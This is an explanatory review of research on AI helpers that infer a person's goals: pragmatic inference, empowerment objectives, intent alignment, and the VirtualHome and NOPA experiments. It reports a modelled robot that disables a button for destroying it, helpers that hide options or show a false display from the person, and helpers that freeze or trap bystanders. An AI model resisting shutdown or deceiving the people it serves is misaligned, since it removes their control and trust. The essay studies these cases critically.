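### A ceiling on what one action can show

Even a person who never makes mistakes may be unable to show the helper what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and it explains why the person in their block-building example couldn't correct the robot.

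To see it at the table, suppose there are two diners and the helper has narrowed the possibilities to two goals. "Water only" means two water glasses, and "both kinds" means one water glass and one wine glass. The person fetches one glass and the helper fetches the other. Someone who wants water only must take a water glass first. Someone who wants both kinds may start with either, so a literal helper, which assumes that people act as they would if they were working alone, expects them to start with a water glass half the time. If the helper's belief in water only is $b$ and the person takes a water glass, the belief rises to

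$$\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

From a starting belief of 0.25, this gives 0.4. The helper still thinks "both kinds" is more likely, so it brings a wine glass, even though the person took the only sensible action for someone who wants water only. If the person had started with a wine glass, the helper would have brought a water glass, so the table ends up with one of each either way. As with the blocks, the person can't get the result they want whenever the helper's starting belief in the true goal is below one third.

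More generally, suppose $k$ first actions are equally good for the true goal and $m$ are equally good for the alternative. An action in both sets can raise the belief in the true goal from $b$ to at most $mb/(mb+k(1-b))$. If $k$ and $m$ are equal, the helper learns nothing from such an action. If the alternative has five equally good first actions and the true goal has only one, the belief would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, which is enough to change what the helper brings.

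The ceiling applies to a single action. Waiting for the person's second glass would reveal the goal but leave the helper nothing to fetch. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* offers a way to identify revealing moments in advance. Its robot scores each state by how differently people with different goals would act next. One measure it allows is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. The choice of first glass scores 0.5, and the next choice scores 1 once a water glass is on the table. If the helper had moved first, it could have brought a water glass, which both goals include, and left the revealing choice to the person.

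### Reading an action as a message

A pragmatic helper gets past the ceiling by assuming that the person chose their action partly to inform the helper. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this interpretation in one round, starting from an imagined literal helper. In this example, each glass scores +1 if the person wants it on the table and −1 if they don't, and the belief in water only starts again at 0.25.

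1. The literal helper sees the person take a water glass, and its belief rises to 0.4. It now expects a total of 0.8 if it brings another water glass and 1.2 if it brings a wine glass. This imagined helper is itself noisily rational, with a β of 1, so it brings the water glass with probability 0.40. If the person takes a wine glass instead, it is certain that they want both kinds, and it brings a water glass with probability 0.88.
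2. A person who wants water only anticipates this. Starting with a water glass earns them 2 points with probability 0.40 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.80. Starting with a wine glass averages −0.24, so they take a water glass.
3. A person who wants both kinds would average 1.20 by starting with a water glass and 1.76 by starting with a wine glass. Working alone, they would have no reason to prefer either. With this helper, they should start with the wine glass, because it removes all doubt.
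4. The pragmatic helper expects people to reason this way. When it sees a water glass come out first, it infers that someone who wanted both kinds would have taken a wine glass. As the person's β grows, its belief in water only approaches 1, and it brings another water glass.

This works only if the imagined literal helper has a small chance of taking an action other than the one it thinks best. If it always took the action it thought best, the table would end up with one of each whatever the person did, so the person would have no reason to prefer either glass as the first.

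The person also has to be fairly consistent. If their β is 5, the pragmatic helper's belief that they want water rises from 0.25 to only 0.86. With a β of 1, it rises to 0.40, and the helper still brings the wine glass.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In these games, a person who anticipates the literal helper has one or more best first actions for each goal, and no two goals share any of them. Signalling the goal must also leave the pair able to do as well as if the helper had known it from the start. The two-glass example meets both conditions. The full table-setting problem meets them only if the person has at least twelve different first actions, one for each goal. It does not meet them if signalling takes an extra step, such as a special trip for a wine glass before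 laying the forks.

The block-building test was a calculation with no participants. It covered a range of starting beliefs, *b*. As the simulated person became more rational, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2*b*/(1 + *b*), while the pragmatic robot's belief approached certainty. This held even when *b* was 0.01, where the literal robot's limit is about 0.02.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues had earlier solved a fuller version of the problem in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), in which the person and robot reason about each other throughout the task. In their simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach, and the pragmatic robot takes this as evidence against salad, because someone making salad would have added it. With four recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of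 the time, compared with 46% when the robot read actions literally and the person ignored what it might infer. With a β of 1, these figures fell to 29% and 24%.

Such signals also need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object is the obvious code, but pressing blue for the red one would work equally well if both the person and the helper expected it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method settles on a code by starting from how someone would act alone, so the natural choice is that choosing a water glass first means water only.

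### When the person isn't trying to teach

A pragmatic helper can misread someone who is just doing the task. Suppose a person wants both water and wine glasses and happens to take a water glass first. The literal helper correctly brings a wine glass, but the pragmatic helper concludes that the person wants only water glasses and brings a second one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mismatch is never better than the reverse. In any game with a shared payoff, a literal helper paired with a person who is teaching does at least as well as a pragmatic helper paired with a person who isn't. In the two-glass example, with a correct starting belief of 0.25 and people who don't make mistakes, the average scores are:

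| | Person acts to teach | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic helper | 2 | 1.25 |
| Literal helper | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proof compares these cells. A literal helper is by definition the best partner for someone acting as if alone, so its score with that person (1.5) can't be lower than the pragmatic helper's (1.25). A person who adapts to the literal helper does at least as well with it as one who doesn't, so the bottom-left score must also be at least as high as the top-right one. Which helper to build depends on how many people teach, so the theorem alone doesn't settle the choice. In this example, the pragmatic helper does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

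Milli and Dragan then used data from *Showing versus Doing*, a study of teaching by demonstration that Ho and colleagues first published in 2016. Sixty participants moved through grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As Ho and colleagues had predicted, those who were teaching behaved differently, for example by walking over several safe colours to show that they were safe.

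A robot then had to work out from each demonstration which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people told to teach don't all teach the way the teaching model assumes. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

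Giving the robot a model that better predicts people's actions may not help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example in which one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but is worse at identifying the goals behind them. A model can gain accuracy by better predicting actions that would reveal the goal anyway. To infer the goal from ambiguous actions, the robot needs to know how likely those actions are under each goal.

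Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even when its model of them is wrong. The two-glass example supports this. The literal helper produces one of each whichever glass the person takes first. The pragmatic helper produces two water glasses if the person starts with a water glass and one of each if they start with a wine glass, so they can get either result. This standard is closer to keeping the person's options open, while the theorem concerns the average score, so the reply doesn't refute the theorem. The reply also assumes that people will discover how the helper responds, which neither paper tested in a home.

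A helper might learn which kind of person it is dealing with. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) studied a similar problem using incomplete instructions from two speakers, one who relied on context and one who meant only what she said. With the first speaker, GPT filled the gaps from context 98% of the time and Gemini 89%. With the second, GPT still did so 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, even after feedback that such readings were often wrong. Claude did so 92% of the time with both speakers. Some human participants also kept filling the gaps from context but became less confident, while others began to vary their guesses.

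### The self-observation error

A helper that acts alongside the person can also mistake its own behaviour for evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out this error in earlier work on cooperation, in which an agent infers a joint plan from everyone's actions, including its own.

Suppose a helper is unsure whether a person is laying a table for one, which they can easily do alone, or for three, in which case they would want the helper to fetch plates. The helper would stand still on any given turn with probability 0.9 under the plan for one and 0.1 under the plan for three. The person lays out one place, as they would under either plan, and the helper waits because it is unsure. If the helper counts its own stillness as evidence, its belief in a table for one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after one turn and to about 0.99 after two, although the person has done nothing to suggest that they don't need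 help.

The correction is to count only the person's actions:

$$P(g\mid\text{actions})\propto P(g)\prod_t P(a_t^{\text{person}}\mid s_t,g)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the home at step $t$. The mistaken version uses the joint probability of the person's and the helper's actions in each factor, which would be right for an onlooker watching two people carry out a shared plan. But the helper chose to stand still by its own rule, without knowing the plan, so that choice gives no information about the goal. In the example, the corrected belief stays at 0.5.

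The helper has to keep track of what its own actions have changed. If it has already put three plates on the table, the person has no reason to fetch more, so not fetching any is no evidence that they want the table set for one. How the person responds when the helper does nothing is also evidence. If they give up waiting and fetch two more plates, that is good evidence that they want the table set for three.

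### When each can see only part of the home

A person's actions depend on what they believe about the home, which may be out of date. Suppose the helper swapped the wine and water glasses between cupboards last night and the person doesn't know. Someone who wants wine will probably open the cupboard that used to hold the wine glasses. A helper that assumes they know about the swap will lower its probability that they want wine from 0.5 to 0.2, when it should raise it to 0.8. Baker and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in their maze model, where the person can see all of their surroundings. They also sketch a broader version in which an observer infers beliefs as well as goals, based on what the person has been able to see.

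In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the person and the helper each receive their own, possibly incomplete, observations of the world. They ask whether a helper with exactly the same goals as the person would ever hide information from them. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left the person better informed.

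Emmons and colleagues found that such a helper may have reason to interfere with what the person sees when it knows something it can't tell them. In their example, a person is choosing which version of a program to install, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the computer, so it hides the others from the list. A household helper that maintains a display of the available glasses could similarly leave out the cracked ones. A person who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. If the helper can tell the person which glasses are cracked, it doesn't need to hide anything. They prove that free communication from helper to person always removes this reason to interfere, but note that real communication takes time and can fail.

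A helper might also hide information to learn what the person likes. Suppose only water glasses are available, but the helper wants to know for future evenings whether the person prefers wine glasses. It could make the display falsely offer one of each and see which the person chooses. Emmons and colleagues give a similar example with computers, and show that this reason for hiding information disappears if both sides can communicate freely. They add that asking may be cumbersome when there are many decisions. But one question about glasses could cover many evenings without a false display.

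The third reason comes from the noisily rational model. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short note tells the person which option is better, while a long one also tells them by how much. With the short note, the person knows only that the better option is worth 4 on average, and with a β of 1 they pick it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the long note, they almost always pick the better option when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so their average falls to 3.86. The gain from hiding the size of the difference is small, and it depends on people becoming careless when they learn that little is at stake.

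Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product had one feature that the person could see and another that the assistant might see. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the products, which meant it made the choice itself. When the person chose more carefully, hiding products did more harm because the choice made less use of what the person knew. An assistant with no private information never gained by hiding products.

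Interference doesn't have to give the person false beliefs if they know the helper's policy or have a realistic idea of what it might be. Someone who has just brought a helper home may not, and could take a list without wine glasses to mean there are none. Sharing information also makes the helper's problem easier. Finding the best pair of policies when the person and the helper both have private information is NEXP-hard, which probably makes it harder than the PSPACE-complete problem of helping with a hidden goal. If they share everything they know, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

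## Definitions of helpfulness that do not rest on a guessed goal

Weighing expected benefit goes wrong when the person wants a mug and the helper has considered only glasses. Some researchers have therefore looked for a standard of good help that doesn't depend on guessing the goal correctly. They judge a helper by how much the person can do after its help, by what it is trying to do, or by the duties that come with its job.

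### Keeping options open

Empowerment measures how far a person's actions can change what happens. Du and colleagues define it as the largest possible mutual information between the actions $\vec A$ a person might take over the next $T$ steps and the state $S_T$ they end up in:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(\vec a)} I(\vec A;S_T\mid s)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you would learn about the final state from knowing the actions. Empowerment is its maximum over every way the person might choose their actions, so no goal appears in the formula. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different final states the person can reach. Suppose a chair blocks the wine-glass cupboard, so the person can complete only six of the twelve possible table settings. If only finished settings count as final states, moving the chair doubles their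 number and adds one bit. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so only two are worth opening.

Clearing the way helps a person whatever their goal is. Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person heading for a goal square. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals and recorded how often the person reached the goal. The numbers in brackets are the average steps taken in successful runs.

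| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true one included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the goal is quicker than maximising empowerment when the helper has a short, correct list of possible goals. If the list is long or wrong, a helper that infers the goal sometimes pushes a block onto the actual goal. The person then stops next to the block, which gives the helper no new evidence, so neither makes progress. A helper that maximised empowerment would move the block because it is in the person's way.

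Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so the copilot used the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights instead. In practice this made the craft steadier, so the result is better evidence for steadying a hard-to-control vehicle than for counting options in general. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing.

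*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines "effective empowerment" as the mutual information between the person's present action and later states, given how the person and helper actually behave, rather than the maximum over ways the person could behave. If a wine glass and a water glass are equally easy to reach, empowerment is 1 bit. Effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits for someone who takes the wine glass on nine evenings in ten, and zero for someone who always takes it, even though the water glass is still there. So a helper that maximises effective empowerment has little reason to protect an option the person rarely uses.

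The advantage is that a helper can learn this quantity from observed behaviour, even in complicated settings. In the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook, the new method scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for a helper that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. The margins were smaller in two other kitchens. No real people took part in the tests.

The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward the person gets, provided the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person's rewards are spread uniformly over all possible states, so that they are as likely to want the forks in the bath as on the table. In a real home, most reachable states interest no one. A method borrowing the idea of empowerment gave little speedup in the simulated apartments of Puig and colleagues.

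### Options that nobody wants

A helper can increase empowerment by adding useless options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with a robot that can either let the person pursue any of four goals, or block all four and give the person a board of seven switches.

With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, they can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, which leaves the person unable to get anything they want.

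Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from what happens. They prove that this amount stays the same if the robot consistently delivers the wrong outcome. Suppose a helper brings water glasses whenever the person signals for wine, and wine glasses whenever they signal for water. The signals still determine the result, so an onlooker could learn just as much from it, but the person never gets the right glass.

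Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both problems by measuring whether people can attain goals. For each goal $g$ on a list, the robot estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would reach $g$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, two goals that the person can certainly reach are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

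Because $C_g$ allows for mistakes, more choice isn't always better. If a noisily rational person picks from a menu, the robot should offer about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With ζ at 2, that means about six glasses for someone with a β of 2, and about two when tiredness lowers their β to 1. The robot also has a reason to check instructions. In one model, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay discounts success by 1%. Asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. These results come from calculations about simplified situations, without human participants.

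A helper that measures attainable goals doesn't have to guess which goal the person has, but it still needs a list of possible goals. If no goal on the list involves mugs, the helper has no reason to keep the mug cupboard accessible. Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover every possible state of the world, including those involving mugs. But if every state counts as a separate goal, so does every pattern of light switches, and the measure equals empowerment in a simple choice with predictable results. Someone still has to decide which differences between states matter to people.

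### Who lays the glasses?

Suppose the helper knows that the person wants the kitchen table set, but not whether they want one, two or three settings, or which of two kinds of glasses. That leaves six possible goals. The guests will sit down in 6 steps. The person needs 2 steps to fetch an item from a cupboard and lay it, and 2 steps to put away an unwanted item. If an item is already on a tray on the counter, laying it takes the person 1 step.

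| What the helper has already done | Goals still within reach | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Put three plates, three forks and three glasses of each kind on the tray | 4 | 2 |
| Moved two plates and two forks from the tray to the table | 6 | 2.58 |
| Also laid two wine glasses | 4 | 2 |

The third choice is clearly helpful. The person can finish any of the six tables in time, including a table for one, by putting away one plate and one fork. But they have to lay every glass themselves. If the helper lays two wine glasses, the person no longer has time to set a table for one or three with water glasses. This counts as a loss under the measure, even if the person has been talking about wine all afternoon.

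The answer changes if the helper has a belief about the goal. Suppose the person is equally likely to want each of the three numbers of settings. They then have 4 steps left on average if the glasses stay on the tray. Laying two wine glasses reduces this to 3 if they want wine and raises it to 8 if they want water. So laying the glasses saves the person steps on average if the helper thinks the probability that they want wine is above 0.8. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar compromise, in which the robot weights each goal by a changing estimate of its probability. They add that adjusting how fast the robot learns would make it behave anywhere between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance.

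*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) offers another answer to the complaint about the glasses. Its coding assistant adds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then stops, so that the person skips the routine parts and makes the important design decisions. A table-setting version with a probability threshold of 0.9 would lay the first plate and fork, because every goal includes them. It would also lay the first wine glass for someone who nearly always uses one, but leave the glass to someone less predictable. This is closer to what people usually mean by help. The method avoids modelling goals, but it relies on predicting what the person would do next, and that prediction can be wrong in much the same way as a guessed goal.

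Inferring goals can also increase a person's options. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their pragmatic robot "maximally empowering" because, in the games where their proof applies, the person can convey and achieve any goal, regardless of what the robot first believed. In the earlier example with two diners, this adds 1 bit of empowerment, because the person can get either of two results, while the literal helper could leave them only one. The pragmatic robot still needs a list of goals, however.

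### Other people at the table

Keeping one person's options open can close off someone else's. For example, if the helper clears the person's route to the table by parking a trolley behind another diner's chair, the other diner can't get out.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a helper trained only to benefit a user disempowered a bystander, using 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid. A bystander counted as disempowered if their actions had less influence on future states than they would have had with a helper that acted at random. Across four versions of the test with different helper abilities, a helper that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts.

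A helper that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96% of cases, so the problem isn't limited to empowerment. The 96% came from a version in which the helper could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it learned to do when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment helper's calculation of the user's options already included random movement by the bystander, which gave that helper less reason to interfere.

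Some of the harm came from the helper doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The user never needed that corner, so the helper left the box where it was.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded the helper for increasing the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original helper had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. A household would have to decide how much inconvenience to one person is acceptable for the sake of helping another, which no measure of empowerment can determine.

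### Trying to do what the person wants

Under Christiano's test, all that matters is whether a helper is trying to do what the person wants. The argument for this test is that helpers can make the same mistake for quite different reasons. Suppose three helpers each put out wine glasses for someone who wants water. The first had watched carefully and had good reason to believe, with probability 0.8, that the person wanted wine glasses. The second hadn't looked, because its designers had rewarded it only for finishing quickly. The third knew that the person wanted water but preferred the look of wine glasses. Counting lost steps gives all three the same score. But telling the first helper about the mistake should improve what it does tomorrow, whereas the third already had the information and ignored it.

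A helper can try to help and still do it badly. For example, the earlier helper that started out 95% sure that the person wanted wine glasses may have been trying to bring the right glass, but it could still make extra work for the person.

A competent helper also has accurate beliefs, plans well and can handle a glass without dropping it. But competence can be hard to separate from good intentions. If a helper keeps setting out wine glasses after a month of corrections, it becomes hard to believe that it is trying to do what the person wants.

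Christiano's test also excludes some helpers that do no visible harm. A robot that only maximises the person's options isn't trying to do what the person wants, unless the person wants options. If it knows the person would like the glasses laid but leaves them on the tray, it fails the test even though it scores well for empowerment.

### The duties of a helper

One could also define helpfulness by what a good household helper ought to do, as one might for a waiter or a carer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should meet normative standards that suit their social role and are agreed on by the people affected. In their view, preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and a theory of how to satisfy preferences cannot show which preferences are acceptable.

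At the table, such standards might include not reaching across someone who is eating, not moving one diner's things for another's convenience, and asking before throwing anything away. The helper can follow these without knowing which glasses the person wants. They also protect the diner trapped behind the trolley, whom the helper wasn't assigned to serve.

Role standards don't settle which glass to bring. A rule such as "use wine glasses for guests" would be wrong for guests who don't drink, and a rule to "find out what people want" would still require the helper to infer what they want. So role standards work better as limits on how the helper acts than as a replacement for learning about the person. Someone also has to set the standards. A company that sells the same helper to a million homes can't negotiate with everyone it will serve, and a household that writes its own rules may leave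 guests without a say.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines several of these ideas. It describes helpfulness as attention to a person's immediate desires, their deeper final goals, the unstated standards a good response should meet, their autonomy and their wellbeing. Anthropic wrote it mainly for AI models that converse with people and carry out tasks on computers, but these parts apply easily to household tasks. Someone who asks for two wine glasses immediately wants two glasses on the table. Their final goal may be a pleasant dinner with a friend. They probably expect the glasses to match and be clean, though they wouldn't think to mention it. Respecting their autonomy means leaving the choice of glass to them, and concern for their wellbeing includes how they will feel about the evening later.

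Listing these separately catches problems that a single measure misses, such as a glass that is the right kind but cracked. They can conflict, and then the helper has to use judgement. This may make good help harder to define and test, but a simple formula gets its precision by leaving some of these things out.

### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose that on Monday the person asks the helper to put the wine glasses away until the weekend, because they are trying to drink less. On Thursday evening they ask for one back, which they will regret on Friday.

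A helper that aims to keep the person's options open has a reason to refuse on Monday and agree on Thursday. Heitzig and Potham's robot would probably ask for confirmation first, but that guards against slips of the tongue, and this request isn't one. They expect, but have not proved, that their robot would withhold things people were likely to harm themselves with, because the harm would reduce people's power later. One glass of wine would hardly reduce that power.

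Christiano's test doesn't settle the matter, because the person sincerely wanted both things. A helper trying to do what they want might remind them of Monday's request and ask which request to follow. Under role standards, the answer depends on the job. A waiter would bring the glass, but a carer whom the person had asked for help cutting down might first remind them of that arrangement. The two should have agreed on Monday how firmly the carer would insist. In Anthropic's terms, the immediate desire conflicts with what may be a deeper goal. Wellbeing is a reason to mention Monday's request, and autonomy is a reason to bring the glass if they still want it, since what they drink at home is their own decision.

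The definitions come apart in more ordinary cases too.

| What the helper does | Keeping the person's options open | Trying to do what the person wants | Meeting the standards of its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the glasses on the tray when it is almost sure the person wants wine glasses laid | Good | Poor | Poor for a waiter, good for a carer helping someone regain skills |
| Lays the wrong glasses after an honest guess | Poor if little time is left | Good | Poor if the household expects it to ask |
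| Clears the person's way by blocking another diner | Good for the person, poor if both count | Good if the person would want it | Poor |
| Locks a cupboard because the person asked it to | Poor | Good | Good if nobody else needs what is inside |

The difference between preserving a person's options and doing what the person wants is sharper when the person no longer wants the helper at all. Heitzig and Potham modelled a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the robot let people pause it but disabled the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce what they could do. A helper trying to do what the person wants would let itself be returned to the shop. Similarly, a waiter who refused to be dismissed because the diners would have fewer options without him would be failing at his job.

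## Inferring the goal in simulated homes

Simulated apartments are convenient for testing a helper that has to guess the person's goal. Researchers can simulate the same dinner with and without help, and compare the helper's guess with the goal they gave the simulated person. Much of this work uses VirtualHome, a simulator in which characters walk around an apartment, open cupboards and carry things.

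### Watching a full demonstration first

In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a helper watches a simulated person do a household task from start to finish and infers the goal. The two then move to a different apartment, where they have to reach the same goal together as quickly as possible. Each goal is a list of conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Some goals use wine glasses and others use water glasses, to reflect people's different preferences.

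The simulated person makes a new plan at every step instead of following a script. They have to search for things and remember where they have looked. If the helper has already put out the plates, the person moves on to the forks.

After one demonstration, the helper's model found 96% of the conditions in the goal, and 85% of the conditions it listed were right. These figures fell to 64% and 68% when a goal combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, because the model had been trained on only one activity at a time. *Watch-And-Help* reports that the best helper still gave an average speedup of 0.21 on these mixed tasks. But the pair finished only 88.6% of them within the 250-step limit, while the person working alone finished 95.4%.

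To see how much harm a wrong guess could do, Puig and colleagues also gave the helper a random goal. It then came into conflict with the person in 40% of episodes, often undoing what the person had just done. In one episode, the person wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, while the helper's goal was to put it in the dishwasher. The helper kept taking the glass away and the person kept bringing it back until time ran out.

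The helper was good at planning, which made the problem worse. It had fixed on a goal before it started helping and could not revise it. Someone putting the same glass back on the table is strong evidence that they want it there, but this helper ignored it. A helper that took random actions made no significant difference on average, and it sometimes saved time because it opened cupboards, which let the person see inside.

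Real people handled the conflict better. In one experiment, six people did the tasks alone by controlling the simulated person. In another, 12 people worked with three different helpers over 90 trials. When the helper kept taking the wine glass, one participant put everything else on the table first and then came back for it. The test ended as soon as everything was in place, so the helper could not take the glass away again, as it would have done in a real home.

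### Guessing while the person works

A household helper rarely gets to watch someone do a whole task before helping with it. Puig and colleagues therefore removed the demonstration in Online Watch-And-Help, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working towards it. There are 661 possible goals across five types of task.

| Task | What can vary | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three settings, wine or water glasses, kitchen or coffee table | 12 |
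| Load the dishwasher | Any mix of three to seven forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | Any mix of three to seven salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three portions, cupcakes or puddings, and three places to put them | 18 |
| Get snacks | Nothing | 1 |

The test has 100 episodes, set in two apartments that Puig and colleagues kept out of training. They score each helper by its average speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with the helper, minus 1. A speedup of 1 means the task takes half as many steps, and a negative speedup means the helper slowed the person down.

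The helper they built for this test, NOPA, works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the apartment now with how it was at the start, and proposes 20 goals. The same goal can come up more than once.
2. For each proposed goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. The goal and the predicted plan together make one hypothesis.
3. When the person acts, the helper rejects every hypothesis whose plan doesn't include that action.
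4. The helper looks at what would happen under the remaining hypotheses, such as a plate reaching the kitchen table, and chooses the most valuable of these subgoals to work on.
5. It takes one step towards that subgoal and then looks again. When no hypotheses remain, or 15 steps have passed, it draws 20 new ones.

The helper estimates the probability that something is part of the person's goal as the share of its hypotheses that include it. If 18 out of 20 hypotheses include a plate on the kitchen table, the probability is 0.9.

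Step 3 is a crude form of inverse planning. It removes a hypothesis after a surprising action, whereas the noisily rational model only makes the goal less likely. The network can propose the same goal again in the next round, so one absent-minded action does not rule it out permanently. Several hypotheses can also share a goal but differ in their plans, which allows for people doing the same task in different orders, such as fetching the glasses before the plates.

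The self-observation error can occur because the network's input includes changes the helper has made. If the helper puts a plate on the coffee table, the network may treat it as a sign that the person wants plates there. Checking the hypotheses against the person's own actions helps correct this. For example, if the person then carries a fork to the kitchen table, the helper rejects the plans that involve the coffee table.

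In one test episode, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 they walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA rejected goals involving apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. At step 8 they picked up a fork. NOPA then inferred with confidence that they wanted at least one place setting, and on the next step the helper went to get a plate. Which table to use was still unclear until step 10, when the person headed for the kitchen table. The number of settings became clear later, as the person kept setting the table.

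### Deciding what to fetch

NOPA gives each possible subgoal *e* a value:

$$V(e)=w_r\,p(e)\max(L_M-L_H,\,0)-w_c\,L_H-w_m\,\Delta D$$

Here *p*(*e*) is the probability that the subgoal is needed, $L_M$ is the number of steps the person would take to reach it, and $L_H$ is the number the helper would take. $\Delta D$ is how much further the apartment would be from its original state. The weights $w_r$, $w_c$ and $w_m$ are 1, 1 and 5.

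Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get an item onto the table, and the helper would need 8 and would have to move one object. A plate with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 22 − 8 − 5 = 6.8. A wine glass with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 22 − 8 − 5 = −2. Leaving everything in place scores 0, so the helper fetches the plate. If the glass were the only option, the helper would wait. The glass is worth fetching when its probability is above 13/22, or about 0.59.

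The formula subtracts 5 for moving an object, even if it is the right one. This makes the helper less likely to disturb the apartment for a small gain, but it doesn't estimate the harm a mistake would do. In the earlier calculation of expected benefit, the extra 4 steps for putting away the wrong glass applied only when the helper guessed wrong.

The same formula explains why the helper sometimes hands an object to the person and lets them choose the table. Suppose 18 of the 20 hypotheses include a plate, which goes on the kitchen table in half of these and on the coffee table in the other half. Putting a plate on the kitchen table then has a probability of 0.45 and scores 0.45 × 22 − 8 − 5 = −3.1. But in all 18, the person picks up a plate first. If that would take them 25 steps and the helper can hand them one in 7, handing it over scores 0.9 × 18 − 7 − 5 = 4.2.

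Putting an object back reverses the last term. If the helper is holding a fork that nobody needs, returning it to the drawer brings the apartment closer to its original state and adds 5. The helper therefore returns the fork if the drawer is less than 5 steps away and there is nothing more valuable to do. In one episode, the helper picked up a fork, saw the person put what turned out to be the last fork needed on the table, and put its own back.

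These step counts are illustrative. NOPA predicts only 15 steps of the person's plan and treats anything later as 100 steps away. With 100 steps instead of 30, the wine glass scores 33, so the helper is much more willing to risk fetching things the person won't get to for a while. But the plate then scores 69.8, so the helper still fetches it first, and in the meantime it may see which glasses the person wants.

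### Which parts of NOPA matter

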